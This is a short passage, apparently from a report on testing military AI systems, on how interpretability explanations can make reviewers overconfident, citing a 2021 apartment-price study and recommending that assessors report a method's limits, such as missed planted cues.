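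Even an accurate explanation can make people less careful. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Participants who could see how the model worked were worse than those who could not at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. An official reading a 300-page safety case could have the same difficulty, though the study's participants were not weapons testers.

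The danger is greater when the explanation is false. A reviewer who sees the turret highlighted in every picture may stop asking whether the test images came from the same muddy field. Assessors can make this less likely by reporting the method's limits along with its result. For example, "We found no reliance on mud, using a method that missed 3 of the 30 cues we planted" is more useful than "The network does not rely on mud."
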